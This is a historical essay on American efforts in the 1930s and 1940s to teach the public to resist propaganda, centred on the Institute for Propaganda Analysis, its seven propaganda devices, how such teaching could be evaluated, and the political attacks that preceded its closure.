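# Teaching the public to resist propaganda: programmes from the 1930s and 1940s, their results, and lessons for AI

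## What resisting propaganda meant, and how to tell whether teaching it works

Propaganda is communication designed to move a public's opinions or actions toward a set end. American teachers and psychologists in the 1930s used the word in roughly this sense, which covered soap advertisements and election speeches as well as the output of dictators' ministries. Before and during the Second World War, some of them, along with newspapers and several governments, tried to make ordinary people harder to influence. Schoolchildren learned to name the tricks of persuasion, newspapers printed rumours next to their refutations, and the US Army compared ways of putting an argument to soldiers. Researchers measured the results of some of these programmes, and politicians attacked several of them. Interest in the same methods revived after 2016, when false stories online became a political issue, and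 has grown again now that AI systems can write persuasive text cheaply.

### Why propaganda became a public worry

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson gave the journalist George Creel the job of persuading the public to support it. Creel's Committee on Public Information produced posters, films, songs, cartoons and press releases. Using Creel's statistics, the social psychologist Kimball Young reported in *Social Psychology* (1930) that the committee had issued more than 75 million pamphlets, bulletins and leaflets, in a country of about 100 million people. They included 5.5 million copies of a single title, *The Kaiserite in America*, and nearly five million bulletins for the "four-minute" speakers, volunteers who gave short patriotic talks. American university professors had been amazed in 1914 when ninety-three German professors signed a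 document clearing Germany of blame for the war, but a few years later many of the Americans were writing pamphlets and telling their classes that Germany had planned it.

The regret came afterwards, when some of the most effective wartime stories turned out to be false, such as the British tale of German "corpse factories" that processed dead soldiers. The government and the press had worked on such stories together, according to an essay in The Bulwark.

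Clyde Miller, who later ran the best-known American centre for teaching people to analyse propaganda, came to regret helping to convict the socialist leader Eugene Debs. *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022) bases its account on Miller's recollections and biographies of Debs. In June 1918 Miller, then a reporter on the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, took down an anti-war speech by Debs in shorthand and telephoned the federal prosecutor to report a breach of the Espionage Act. Officials in Washington did not want to prosecute, but Miller and the paper kept up the pressure until the prosecutor went ahead. Miller was a lead witness, and Debs was sentenced to ten years. Miller then spent six months in France and changed his mind. "I decided Debs was right and I was wrong," he wrote in 1963, without explaining what in France had persuaded him. Memories 45 years old deserve some caution,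 but many other Americans also came to feel that propaganda had tricked them into the war.

By 1935 "propaganda" was a term of abuse. In *Psychology and Propaganda*, the psychologists Doob and Robinson (1935) attributed this largely to the First World War and thought the popular view naive. People called a message propaganda when they disliked its politics and education when they approved, although both might work through the same psychological mechanisms. An emotional appeal could sell a quack remedy or teach motorists to drive carefully.

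Radio and the dictators then made the matter urgent. One speaker could now reach a national audience at home. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit, had an estimated 30 million listeners for broadcasts full of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Nazi propaganda reached into American politics too, and Schiffrin notes that German agents wrote speeches for Ernest Lundeen, a US senator from Minnesota. Communist propaganda alarmed at least as many people. A House of Representatives committee under Martin Dies investigated both communists and fascists, though critics complained that it spent too much of its effort on the communists. In the preface to its first volume of studies, Miller's Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) wrote that the first task of any dictatorship is to build "a powerful propaganda machine" to bring the whole people into line.

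The older liberal answer to propaganda was to let everyone speak and trust the truth to win. Doob and Robinson thought this had worked tolerably well while the voices were small and independent. They thought it stopped working once a few newspaper chains could "turn a peaceful people into rabid warriors", or a rich advertiser could push doubtful medical advice that nobody else could afford to rebut. Most countries had by then put opinion under government control instead. Anyone who rejected both approaches needed another response to propaganda, and one obvious candidate was to teach the audience to resist it.

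### Lippmann and Dewey on what citizens can judge

Whether it was worth teaching the public to resist propaganda depended on how well citizens could judge public affairs, a question the journalist Walter Lippmann had raised in *Public Opinion* (1922). Lippmann had served as an intelligence officer in the First World War and had seen how closely news reporting was tied to the war effort. He argued that most public affairs happen out of citizens' sight, so citizens act on pictures of events that other people have supplied. Officials control much of the access to the facts, and since they must choose what to release, "every leader is in some degree a propagandist". Lippmann called the result the "manufacture of consent", an old art that he thought psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved.

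Lippmann proposed to cure this with bureaus of experts rather than by training citizens. He argued that everyone is an outsider to all but a few parts of modern life, and that outsiders lack the time, attention and equipment to judge particular questions. The bureaus would collect facts for officials and legislators, shifting the burden of expert opinion from the ordinary citizen "towards the responsible administrator". He thought outsiders could judge procedure, such as whether the interested groups got a hearing and whether someone counted the ballots honestly. Lippmann imagined a steel dispute in which the employer says the men are well paid and the union says they are exploited. A neutral chairman sends for the wage tables and the official cost-of-living figures, finds that two groups of workers fall short, and asks for the company's books, but the employer refuses. A newspaper reader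 who could never have worked out a fair wage can still draw a conclusion from that refusal.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this but drew a different conclusion. He argued that experts who form a class of their own lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, just as a shoemaker knows less than the wearer about where a shoe pinches. Citizens need only enough judgement to see what other people's findings mean for their common concerns, and don't have to carry out the investigations themselves. Dewey thought nobody could yet measure the public's capacity for judgement, because secrecy and propaganda had kept from it the facts that good judgement requires. Judgement also depends on the knowledge a society teaches and circulates, which is why an ordinary mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes when Newton could not have. Dewey therefore saw the public's real problem as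 improving the conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion.

Schudson (2008), in *The "Lippmann-Dewey Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, shows that Lippmann and Dewey hardly debated, though textbooks often present their disagreement as a great debate. Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably, then set out a different view in lectures that became *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), and Lippmann never replied. Scholars in the 1980s and 1990s created the "debate" and, in Schudson's view, wrongly cast Lippmann as an enemy of democracy. Everyone is an "outsider" in Lippmann's sense on most questions, and the term does not imply a lack of intelligence.

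The narrower disagreement that remains bears directly on propaganda lessons. If Lippmann was right, a course that expects pupils to weigh the merits of a tariff or a treaty will fail because they lack the time and knowledge, however good the teacher. A course that teaches them to ask who is speaking, who pays and who has not been heard might still do some good. Dewey gave reasons to hope for more. Miller's institute drew on both men. Its 1938 preface quotes Lippmann's picture of the private citizen as a deaf spectator in the back row, then calls on teachers to impress on citizens their duty to search out matters for themselves, which is close to the remedy Lippmann had given up on. Neither Lippmann nor Dewey ran an experiment to see how far schooling could go.

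### Suppress it, answer it or analyse it

Miller gave the best-known summary of the options in a 1939 lecture at Town Hall in New York, where he listed suppressing propaganda, answering it with counterpropaganda, and analysing it. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had opened its first public letter with the same list in October 1937. Time magazine called Miller "one of the most skillful propagandists of his time" when it reported the launch.

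The lecture also gave reasons, which the Columbia Journalism Review reprints in an article on the institute. The lecture argued that suppression went against democratic principles and the US Constitution. Counterpropaganda was legitimate "but often intensifies cleavages", or divisions among the public. Analysis "cannot hurt propaganda for a cause that we consider 'good'".

Much depends on that last claim, which is not obviously true. Charities use testimonials and slogans just as demagogues do. Pupils who learn to see testimonials as a trick may discount them everywhere, and the lesson would then hurt good causes as well as bad ones. Miller was in effect predicting how trained people would respond to messages for good and bad causes, and an experiment can test that prediction.

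The programmes in the following sections used analysis or something close to it. Some taught people to break propaganda down into its parts. Others gave them a weakened version of a hostile argument together with its refutation, a method psychologists later named inoculation. The wartime newspaper columns against rumour were closer to counterpropaganda, because their editors answered particular falsehoods, but many also tried to teach readers how rumours work.

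### What a lesson can change

People who run such programmes often say that a lesson "worked" when they mean quite different things by it.

*Recognition* is being able to spot and name a propaganda technique. A pupil who sees a film star in a cigarette advertisement and says "testimonial" has recognised the technique but may still buy the cigarettes.

*Resistance* means changing one's attitude less than an untrained person would in response to a persuasive message. The definition applies whether or not the message is true, so someone who is not persuaded by a sound appeal to get vaccinated has resisted it.

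*Discernment* is the difference between how much someone believes true claims and how much they believe false ones. *General scepticism* is lower belief in all claims, including true ones. Gaining either can feel much the same, because both involve becoming warier of being fooled.

A message has a *boomerang effect* when it moves its audience away from the view its makers wanted to promote. For example, a film against prejudice boomerangs if it leaves some viewers more prejudiced.

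Discernment and general scepticism need to be measured separately. Suppose that before any lesson, people believe 60% of the true claims they see and 40% of the false ones. One class then takes lesson A and another takes lesson B.

| Invented figures | True claims believed | False claims believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After lesson A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
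| After lesson B | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Both lessons reduce belief in false claims, and lesson B reduces it more. But lesson B reduces belief in true claims just as much as in false ones, so its pupils are no better than before at telling the two apart. Only lesson A improves discernment, though an evaluator who asked only about false claims would pick lesson B.

How much this matters depends on how many of the claims people meet are true. In the same invented example, if 90 of every 100 claims are true, people would judge 60 correctly before the lesson, 61 after lesson A and 48 after lesson B. If only 10 are true, they would judge 69 correctly after lesson A and 72 after lesson B. Lesson B gives better results than lesson A only if fewer than a quarter of the claims are true. Doubting everything is reasonable for someone surrounded by lies, but it would lead someone reading an ordinary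 newspaper to reject many true claims.

Measuring discernment also requires somebody to decide which claims are true, and psychologists between the wars knew this was awkward. *The construction of 'critical thinking'* (Lamont, 2020) describes two ways they handled it. Goodwin Watson, a psychologist at Columbia, avoided the problem by scoring consistency in the 1925 tests of "fair-mindedness". A person could believe in faith cures or not, but lost marks for condemning them among Roman Catholics and accepting them among Protestant evangelicals. Those tests grew into the Watson-Glaser Tests of Critical Thinking of 1938, and Edward Glaser also helped Miller's institute with its own opinion tests. Other psychologists decided the answers themselves. H. K. Nixon gave students a list of superstitions before and after a course to count how many they had dropped. Nixon admitted that scientists would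 argue about some of the items, and relied on what most psychologists would probably say.

A consistency score can't show whether someone has begun to believe fewer lies. A list of only superstitions can't be used to tell lesson A from lesson B, because it contains no true claims for the pupils to go on believing.

### What a fair test of resistance needs

Resistance is defined by comparison with untrained people, so a test needs a control group of similar people, ideally assigned by lot, who do not get the lesson. Without one, an experimenter can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Opinions about Germany in 1939, for example, were going to change whatever teachers did. People also tend to answer a questionnaire differently the second time because they have seen it before.

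Both groups must then receive the same persuasive message, and the result is the difference between how far each group's opinions move. A careful experimenter adds two more groups, one with the lesson and one without, that never receive the message. These groups show whether the lesson itself shifts opinion on the topic. If a teacher illustrates every trick with a Coughlin broadcast, pupils may come to dislike Coughlin, and a fall in his support would then look like resistance when the class had received counterpropaganda.

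The test message has to be a real attempt to persuade. A worksheet that asks pupils to find the trick in a passage has already told them there is one, and noticing that is usually the hard part. Young thought the defining feature of propaganda in the strict sense was that the propagandist hides his aim from the audience. Doob and Robinson added that outside the laboratory people "are not nearly so cooperative" as student subjects, and that most would rather not notice that someone is indoctrinating them. They also held that a suggestion succeeds by arousing attitudes people already have. The test message should therefore suit the test-takers' prejudices, since propaganda for a cause one dislikes is easy to resist, and it should not be one they have already analysed in class.

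The remaining difficulty is finding out whether the effect lasts. A test on the afternoon of the lesson measures partly memory and partly the wish to please a teacher. Propagandists repeat themselves for months, varying the reasons they give, so a defence that has worn off by the second week is of little use. Experimenters therefore have to test both the trained group and the control group again weeks or months later. This is difficult in schools and armies because people move away, graduate or are posted overseas, and those who remain may differ from those who left.

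### Backlash in the mind and backlash in politics

People used to raise two very different complaints against propaganda lessons. One was that the lessons could make pupils cynical. *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), an American Historical Association booklet for soldiers' discussion groups, called it a serious mistake to overrate propaganda and an equally serious one to suppose that everything in the newspapers and on the radio was propaganda. Miller's institute had assured teachers that its kind of critical thinking would by its very nature not produce "attitudes of cynicism and defeatism". But examining the lessons can't show whether they cause general scepticism or a boomerang effect. People have to be tested in the way described above, with true claims as well as false ones.

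The other complaint concerned the teachers. Political backlash means attacks, investigations, funding cuts or closure aimed at the people who run a programme, and historians trace it through committee records, newspaper columns and letters between deans. Either problem can occur without the other. A dull course could make a whole school cynical without provoking any politicians. A course that works might draw more attacks than one that doesn't, because the people whose messages it criticises have a reason to want it closed. The investigation of Miller's institute by Dies's committee is good evidence about American politics in 1941, but it is no evidence about whether the institute's study guides helped teenagers resist propaganda.

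## The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937–1942

### Filene's money and Miller's plan

Edward Filene owned a department store in Boston, paid for liberal reform projects and campaigned for President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. By 1937 he believed that newspaper publishers and bankers were working together to turn the public against the New Deal. That March an associate wrote on his behalf to Clyde Miller, an associate professor at Columbia University's Teachers College, to ask what he had learned about who controlled large organisations such as chambers of commerce. Miller answered that nobody had yet published anything to help ordinary people spot propaganda or tell them what to do about it.

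The two men met in Boston on 29 March with the public relations consultant Edward Bernays and the Harvard geologist Kirtley Mather. Miller then drafted a proposal with James Mendenhall, who worked at an experimental school attached to Teachers College. When the group met again in New York, Filene offered Miller $10,000 at once, and he and Miller then agreed on three years of support. Filene died in September, a month before the first bulletin came out.

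Historians disagree about how much Filene spent. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis recorded a grant of $10,000 from his Good Will Fund in the preface to its first volume, and *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) describes a guarantee of three years' funding. *Teaching about Propaganda* (Hobbs and McGee) puts the total at more than $1 million. That figure is hard to believe, because the Institute's director was complaining of too little money in its first winter and the Institute ran out altogether in its fifth year.

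Filene wanted the money used for political work. *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) quotes letters from the Institute's archive that show Filene had a two-part plan. One of his foundations would pay for counterpropaganda against business interests, and the new institute would teach people "how to think". He expected this teaching to make them harder for those interests to sway. In June 1937 he warned Miller that he would give less if the project became "largely a 'scientific' movement instead of real 'propaganda'". On paper, however, the charter barred the Institute from engaging in propaganda and from trying to influence legislation.

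The Institute was a non-profit corporation, legally separate from Teachers College, where Miller kept his post while running it. The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril was its first president, and its board included the historian Charles Beard and the sociologist Robert Lynd. Subscribers paid two dollars a year for a monthly bulletin, *Propaganda Analysis*, and Violet Edwards, the educational director, wrote a guide for teachers and leaders of adult discussion groups. Miller had reason to expect that schools would be interested. In a survey of 500 teachers that August by professors at Teachers College and New York University, 98% said schools should study propaganda critically.

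### The seven devices

The second bulletin, published in November 1937, made the Institute famous. Miller wrote it, though it was unsigned. He started from the premise that people are fooled by propaganda mainly because they don't recognise it, and he described seven common devices. He thought each one worked by stirring emotion so that the audience would not consider the evidence.

| Device | How it works | Example in the 1937 bulletin |
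|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Attaches a bad label to an idea or person | Al Smith, a former presidential candidate, implying that Roosevelt was a communist by saying the country could have only one capital, "Washington or Moscow" |
| Glittering generalities | Attaches a "virtue word" instead | "The right to work" and "social justice", used to sell programmes on labour disputes |
| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of something people revere | A cartoonist drawing Uncle Sam disapproving of a budget for unemployment relief |
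| Testimonial | Has somebody vouch for, or against, a product or policy | A smoker recommending Camel cigarettes for the "lift" they give a tired person |
| Plain folks | Presents the speaker as an ordinary person | Candidates pitching hay and raiding the kitchen cupboard for apple pie in front of reporters |
| Card stacking | Selects, distorts or invents facts | Publicity that turns an ordinary prize fighter into a probable world champion |
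| Band wagon | Urges people to follow the crowd | "Don't throw your vote away. Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win." |

Miller had been working on the list for some time. Sproule found a version with six devices in a school administrators' yearbook, probably finished in the autumn of 1936, and another that Miller and Edwards had applied to that year's presidential campaign. Transfer was then called "flag waving". When Miller needed copy for the early bulletins, he seems to have adapted his teaching notes. The result spread quickly, and newspapers, ministers, patriotic groups and teachers wrote in for permission to reprint it. Edgar Dale, a board member and an expert on teaching with film, thought it reduced some very complicated fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. Pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". But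 one undergraduate told Lynd that the bulletin read like a freshman's attempt to summarise a book by Harold Lasswell, the leading academic authority on propaganda.

The list suited the citizen Lippmann had described, who has no time to study a tariff but can notice how somebody is arguing for one. Readers can see six of the devices at least partly in the message itself, but they usually can't see card stacking, because they can't tell that a fact is missing unless they already know it. Miller admitted in the same bulletin that it was the hardest device to detect, sometimes because "we lack the information necessary to nail the lie". This was a serious gap, since leaving things out is one of the most common ways to mislead people.

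Spotting a device also doesn't show that the message is false. In *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, the Institute's first book, Lee and Lee (1939) stressed that a testimonial can give honest emphasis to an accurate idea, and that all seven devices have fair uses. Naming the device was supposed to make the reader stop and look at the evidence. A pupil who learned only the names could use them as reasons to reject nearly any speech.

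### The ABCs

In December 1937 Miller published a second set of rules, "Some ABC's of Propaganda Analysis", which dealt mostly with the reader's own mind. Schiffrin gives this date for the version that runs from A to G, but the December bulletin has a plain numbered list. Two years later Lee and Lee printed the lettered form, which asked readers to:

- *ascertain* the conflict behind the propaganda;
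- *behold* their own reaction to that conflict;
- *concern* themselves with current propaganda rather than old examples;
- *doubt* that their opinions were their own;
- *evaluate* those opinions with the greatest care;
- *find* the facts before coming to a conclusion;
- *guard* against "omnibus words", such as "liberty", that mean different things to different people.

The fourth and fifth rules are the unusual ones. Miller argued that inheritance and environment largely determined people's opinions, and that people trusted speakers who seemed "our kind of people" and distrusted others. He therefore advised readers to ask whether they held a view because their fathers had been lifelong Democrats, or because they had grown up as Methodists or as the children of employers who fought trade unions. They should then suspend judgement and ask who the propagandist was, what he wanted and whether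 his interests matched those of most citizens.

Miller borrowed a test for omnibus words from Sam Tucker, a newspaper columnist in Decatur, Illinois. Tucker took sentences from two recent political speeches and replaced every fine-sounding word he could not pin down with "blah". "Liberty and freedom should mean a fair distribution of the rewards of production" became "Blah and Blah should mean a Blah-blah of the blah of blah". The bulletin suggested that classes compile a "Blah" dictionary before the next big political speech.

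The Institute's study suggestions took self-examination further than most courses would today. A class would argue about something its members cared about, while two or three of them sat to one side and noted which propaganda devices their friends used. When the argument was most heated, the leader would stop it, call for a minute or two of silence and ask why people had taken the sides they had. Members also wrote short "intellectual autobiographies" about their beliefs on politics, religion and money, and who they had got them from. The reason, according to the introduction to the first volume, was that people who study only other people's propaganda begin to feel "smug and mentally superior".

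Hobbs and McGee, who advocate media literacy teaching, think the ABCs were the better half of the Institute's work. They find in them most of what their field now teaches, such as asking who made a message and how one's own values shape the way one reads it. Yet the seven devices survived in textbooks while the ABCs faded. Hobbs and McGee speculate that local religious and political leaders may have disliked lessons that invited children to treat their families as a source of propaganda. A simpler explanation is that teachers can test a class on seven names much more easily than they can mark intellectual autobiographies.

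### Taking a Coughlin speech apart

In *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the devices to the radio speeches of Father Charles Coughlin, the Detroit priest. They marked the speeches phrase by phrase with a symbol for each device. A thumb turned down stood for name calling, a gem that might or might not be genuine for a glittering generality, an old shoe for plain folks and an ace of spades for card stacking. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 1995) reprints the symbols.

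Lee and Lee's short discussion of the word "democracy" shows how they expected readers to proceed. They wrote that people who hear a speaker praise democracy think of the ideas they learned at home, at school and in church, and assume that the speaker means the same. This lowers their "sales resistance". When he then says what the country must do to preserve democracy, they may find that they have accepted a "Corporate State" disguised as democracy. Lee and Lee called this one of Coughlin's tricks.

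The reader would put the gem in the margin beside "democracy", then ask what the word means. Lee and Lee took it to include freedom to discuss public issues and vote on them, and freedom to join organisations that press for better working conditions. The reader would next ask whether the proposal has a legitimate connection with that meaning. The connection is poor, because "Corporate State" was the name of Mussolini's system in Italy, where the state controlled the bodies that spoke for workers and employers. Finally, the reader would set the word aside and judge the plan for state control of unions and business on its merits.

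The second question matters most here, and knowing the device doesn't help much with it, because the reader has to know what a corporate state is. The questions also don't settle the matter for someone who knows and approves. Lee and Lee's final test of any propaganda was to strip away the tricks and ask "Is it something we want?" Some of Coughlin's listeners would have said yes. At best, then, the method protected people who had misunderstood what he was offering. It was less useful against the antisemitism, because listeners who already distrusted Jews needed no trick to persuade them. The Institute noted Coughlin's defence of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. He argued that even if the document was not authentic, it was "factual".

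Miller explained in his foreword why the Institute analysed Coughlin rather than attacking him. He thought a direct counter-attack would flatter such speakers, draw attention to what they said and increase their influence. He did not explain why a book about Coughlin's speeches, in addition to an issue of the bulletin, would not also draw attention to them.

### What the Institute reached and what it measured

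The Coughlin book was a brief sensation and sold some 30,000 copies, a figure Schiffrin takes from Sproule's longer history of the Institute. The bulletin's circulation is less certain. Schiffrin gives it 4,000 subscribers by 1938, citing an article Lee and Lee wrote four decades later. She also cites the Institute's own 1942 statement that it had sold more than 18,000 copies of the bulletin. That is too low for a total, since 4,000 subscribers would have received 48,000 copies in a single year of monthly issues. The Institute may have meant bound volumes or one particular issue.

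The Institute reported in 1938 that more than 400 high schools, colleges and universities had taken part in a trial of its study materials. Schiffrin, again following Sproule, says it corresponded with some 2,500 teachers. The Institute itself claimed that a million schoolchildren were using its methods. Sproule calls this number an estimate and cites a front-page *New York Times* story from February 1941. If those 2,500 teachers account for the whole million, each taught the material to an average of 400 pupils. A high-school teacher with several classes a day might manage that over three years, but only by using the material with nearly every class. The million could cover anything from a term's work to one lesson spent copying down the names of the seven propaganda devices.

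Helen Davis, an English teacher at De Witt Clinton High School in New York, described what a good class could do. Her pupils took a letter headed "In Defense of Hitler", which another student had sent to the magazine *Scholastic* in 1938, and checked it for factual errors and prejudice. They wrote replies, voted for the best and posted them. The magazine's editors then published their own analysis and settled on an editorial policy towards fascism. Davis sat on the Institute's study committee, so she was not a neutral witness. The pupils also knew the letter's purpose from its heading, and they had practised answering an argument that most of them probably already disliked.

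So far as its historians record, the Institute never measured whether its lessons made pupils harder to influence. It sold "Survey of Opinion" tests and advised discussion leaders to hand out questionnaires before and after a debate, but these were teaching aids. It called its work with the 400 schools "experimental" because teachers tried out the materials and sent back suggestions. None of the histories describes a comparison between pupils who had the lessons and similar pupils who did not. Psychologists outside the Institute later made such comparisons, and according to Sproule, they found that teaching the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes.

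Miller nevertheless claimed that no student who had completed the recommended programme was likely to fall for propaganda that incited hatred of Jews or Black Americans. He wrote that the approach would "immunize" students against it, but he had no data to support either claim.

### Complaints about the method

The sociologist William Garber made the most basic objection in 1942, in the *American Journal of Sociology*. He argued that breaking a statement into parts and examining each one coolly does not necessarily lead to understanding it, and that readers who treat propaganda as a set of verbal and psychological tricks forget the circumstances that allow the tricks to work. His example was fascism, whose methods belonged to a fascist setting. A pupil could find all seven devices in a Nazi speech without learning why millions of Germans wanted to hear it.

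Miller had conceded much of this a year earlier. He wrote that detecting propaganda and going no further "may be worse than useless", and he pointed to the exercises in which students traced the history of their own opinions. The bulletin's editors had also moved on to case studies of who was behind a campaign and what they stood to gain, after Cantril complained privately in March 1938 that the Institute was "wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle". In May 1938 they discussed the neglect of the German middle class after the First World War and the industrialist who had helped to fund the Nazi party, the kind of context Garber wanted. The journalist I. F. Stone investigated the Associated Farmers of California for the Institute and concluded that it was essentially a front for banks, utility companies, railroads and big growers who wanted to keep farm labourers out of unions.

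The case studies answer Garber's objection but raise a problem for teaching. Stone travelled to California to do his interviews, and a class could not have reached his findings by applying the seven devices. Pupils who read them were again relying on a distant expert, as Lippmann had said they must. Schools, however, still mostly used the list of devices.

Critics also complained that the Institute's definition of propaganda covered nearly every kind of persuasion. Before the first bulletin went out, Miller's draft concluded that anyone who expresses an opinion is a propagandist, and Beard wrote in the margin, "My God—So is science then!" The published version added that the expression had to be deliberately designed to influence others towards a set end, but this still covered sermons, election speeches and the Institute's own bulletin. Bernays, who made his living from persuasion, wrote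 in his newsletter that nobody could remove propaganda from public debate and be left with the truth. In 1938 Bernard DeVoto accused the Institute in *Harper's* of "excess interpretation".

There was a case for the broad definition. If "propaganda" means only lies, or only the other side's messages, people will never examine their own messages, which the ABCs required them to do. But under the broad definition, a reader who learns that something is propaganda still doesn't know whether to believe it. Miller needed a further test to separate good propaganda from bad, and on Beard's advice he asked whether it conformed to democratic principles. His reply to Bernays was weak. He conceded that nobody knows what absolute truth is, then defended the Institute's scientific standing by listing the eminent men on its board, which Bauer points out is a case of transfer.

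Howard Cummings wrote in 1939 that the most common objection from teachers who had used the material was that students became "cynical and 'smarty'". Bruce Smith asked in 1941 whether the teaching promoted democracy or a general feeling that no newspaper, commentator or politician could be trusted. According to Sproule, board members also wondered whether pupils who learned to label language in class could use the skill anywhere else, and whether they would end up sceptical about everything.

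With Europe at war, the columnist Max Lerner made this complaint political. He wrote in a 1941 book that the Institute had helped turn Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for concealed propaganda in every attempt to warn them about the Nazis, and that the resulting "collective indecision" helped Hitler. The critic Lewis Mumford and others made similar criticisms. Lerner had a point, because a warning about a real danger uses many of the same devices as a false alarm, and someone who discounts both will miss the danger. But he had no evidence that the Institute's readers were slower than other people to recognise the threat, and many Americans who had never heard of the Institute also wanted to stay out of the war.

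Edwards had already promised teachers that the process would not breed cynicism. In 1941 Miller estimated that perhaps two students in fifty might go through a temporary spell of "defeatism, fatalism or cynicism", while the great majority came out with a stronger belief in democracy. At that rate, a million pupils would include 40,000 temporary cynics. But Miller's estimate was an impression, and so were teachers' reports of increased cynicism. Hobbs and McGee write that teachers "discovered" a significant increase, but the evidence they cite is testimony of this kind. Nobody in the dispute tested pupils on true claims as well as false ones, so a teacher who saw a class scoff at a newspaper could not tell whether the pupils were being discerning or were sceptical of everything.

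### Whose politics?

Conservatives suspected the Institute of being a liberal campaign presented as science. Bauer, working from its letters, argues that they were largely right. Its leaders took great care to make it sound neutral. In July 1937 Beard told Miller that a draft was on the level of a Communist party tract and that the Institute's reports should be "as colorless as a telephone book". That November Miller explained to Beard that the first bulletins would be so abstract because readers who had followed them carefully, "especially the more conservative readers", would then be more willing to accept the later analyses of real cases.

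The democratic principles the Institute used to identify good propaganda were also less neutral than they looked. Miller listed four kinds of freedom, including freedom to take part in organisations that promoted better working standards and freedom from oppression based on theories of superiority or inferiority. As Bauer notes, federal law had protected collective bargaining for only two years, and most of the South still kept Black citizens from voting. Both issues were among the most disputed in American politics, and the Institute presented its side as what the Constitution meant.

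Bauer's deeper objection is to Filene and Miller's assumption that a public free of manipulation would reason its way to progressive conclusions. On that assumption, anyone who still disagreed must have been fooled, and ordinary political opposition began to look like a failure to think. Conservatives could also explain disagreement as the result of manipulation. While the Institute was preparing its first bulletins, the *American Mercury* ran a three-part exposé accusing Roosevelt's officials of manipulating a gullible public, and named Filene as one of the culprits.

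In the Institute's defence, it stated its democratic test in its first issue, and Miller never denied having a commitment. He wrote in 1942 that the Institute had been "biased in favor of democracy from its very inception". Its examples also criticised both sides. The November 1937 bulletin reported that Smith's opponents had called him a tool of the Pope, just as he had called Roosevelt a communist, and it found name calling in the communist *Daily Worker* as well as in the newspapers of the conservative publisher William Randolph Hearst. The discussion guides fit Bauer's account less well than the letters do. They told discussion leaders that the purpose was not to agree or even to reach a conclusion, and the first volume's preface expressed the hope that students would respect friends who came to the opposite view.

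The bias is easier to see in the choice of cases. In February 1939 Cantril passed on "constant criticism" that the Institute analysed only reactionary propaganda, and suggested a bulletin on the New Deal, the unions or the communists. He also recalled Miller's usual answer, that at least 90% of the propaganda Americans met was reactionary, though nobody seems to have done a count to support that figure. A bulletin on communist propaganda appeared the next month, over the protests of the psychologist Leonard Doob, who was by then on the board. Doob accepted that the Institute's reputation demanded such an analysis but feared it would help people who equated anything liberal with communism. As Bauer says, both men were weighing the political effect of publishing, which readers did not know.

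A pupil could still use the seven devices to analyse a New Deal speech as easily as one of Coughlin's. Bauer complains that the Institute hid its commitments behind words such as "science" and "truth" when it could have argued for them openly. He does not object to its concern about propaganda or its egalitarian aims.

Other historians have been kinder. Sproule accepts that the devices overlapped and rested on thin theory, but thinks they lost their standing mainly because liberals came to favour intervention in the war and social scientists turned to measurement. Schiffrin blames the changing political climate for the Institute's "seeming failure", as she calls it, and values its faith that education can help citizens judge information. Hobbs and McGee admire the habits of reflection the Institute taught. These judgements are compatible with most of Bauer's facts, because an institute can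 be politically partial and still hand out useful questions. However, these historians tell us more about the Institute's ideas and its enemies than about its pupils.

### Attacks, money and the war

The Institute was bound to make enemies in the press because it named newspapers that it considered reliable, among them the *New York Times* and the *Baltimore Sun*, and others that it did not, such as the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Daily Worker*. Hearst's papers had attacked a Methodist reform group in which Miller was active, and Miller later said that Hearst had told Teachers College that Miller should "lay off". Schiffrin reports this as Miller's own account, and there seems to be no other witness.

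Relations with Congress began well. In May 1939 Miller wrote to Martin Dies, whose House committee was investigating un-American activities, to share leads on domestic fascist groups. He also offered to show Dies the proofs of the bulletin on Coughlin. But the committee was focusing more and more on communists, and in January 1940 the Institute published "Mr. Dies Goes to Town", which argued that many of the committee's witnesses had offered gossip rather than evidence. Mather, by then the Institute's president, signed a letter asking Congress to end the committee's work.

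In February 1941, two days after its story about the million pupils, the *New York Times* reported that the committee was investigating the Institute. Dies's deputy, J. B. Matthews, said that the inquiry had been under way for two years and that members wanted to know who was influencing American students. If that was true, the inquiry had begun before the Institute criticised Dies, and Miller had been offering help to people who were already investigating him. Neither Schiffrin nor Bauer reports any findings from the inquiry.

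Anticommunists on the left were hostile too. In January 1941 Alfred Bingham, editor of the magazine *Common Sense*, told Miller that the Institute's new editorial director, Clyde Beals, was probably a communist, because Beals had edited the journal of the newspaper writers' union. Miller defended Beals and asked for evidence. Bingham responded by printing a note that described the Institute as "long charged with being itself a subtle propaganda agency".

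Meanwhile, the board was splitting over the war. Eduard Lindeman, a former president, resigned in April 1941 because he fully supported Roosevelt's policy of helping Britain and felt he had become a partisan. Others, including Miller, thought that a government at war needed more scrutiny. In the last bulletin, dated 9 January 1942, the editors gave the war as the reason for stopping. They said that people could easily misunderstand dispassionate analysis in an emergency, and that opponents of the war effort might misuse it. They also said that if the Institute made propaganda for the government instead, nobody would trust it as a scientific body.

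Miller had protested against this explanation in November, before the United States entered the war. The "simple fact", he wrote to Beals, was that the Institute could not afford to go on publishing because subscribers were not renewing. The figures support this. Even 4,000 subscribers at two dollars each brought in only $8,000 a year, less than Filene's original grant, and by then there were fewer subscribers. The explanations overlap, since the approach of war might have made readers and donors lose interest, and a congressional investigation could well have done the same. Miller's letter is still the best evidence about the immediate cause, as he wrote it privately to a colleague and had wanted the Institute to continue. *Common Sense* took over the unexpired subscriptions.

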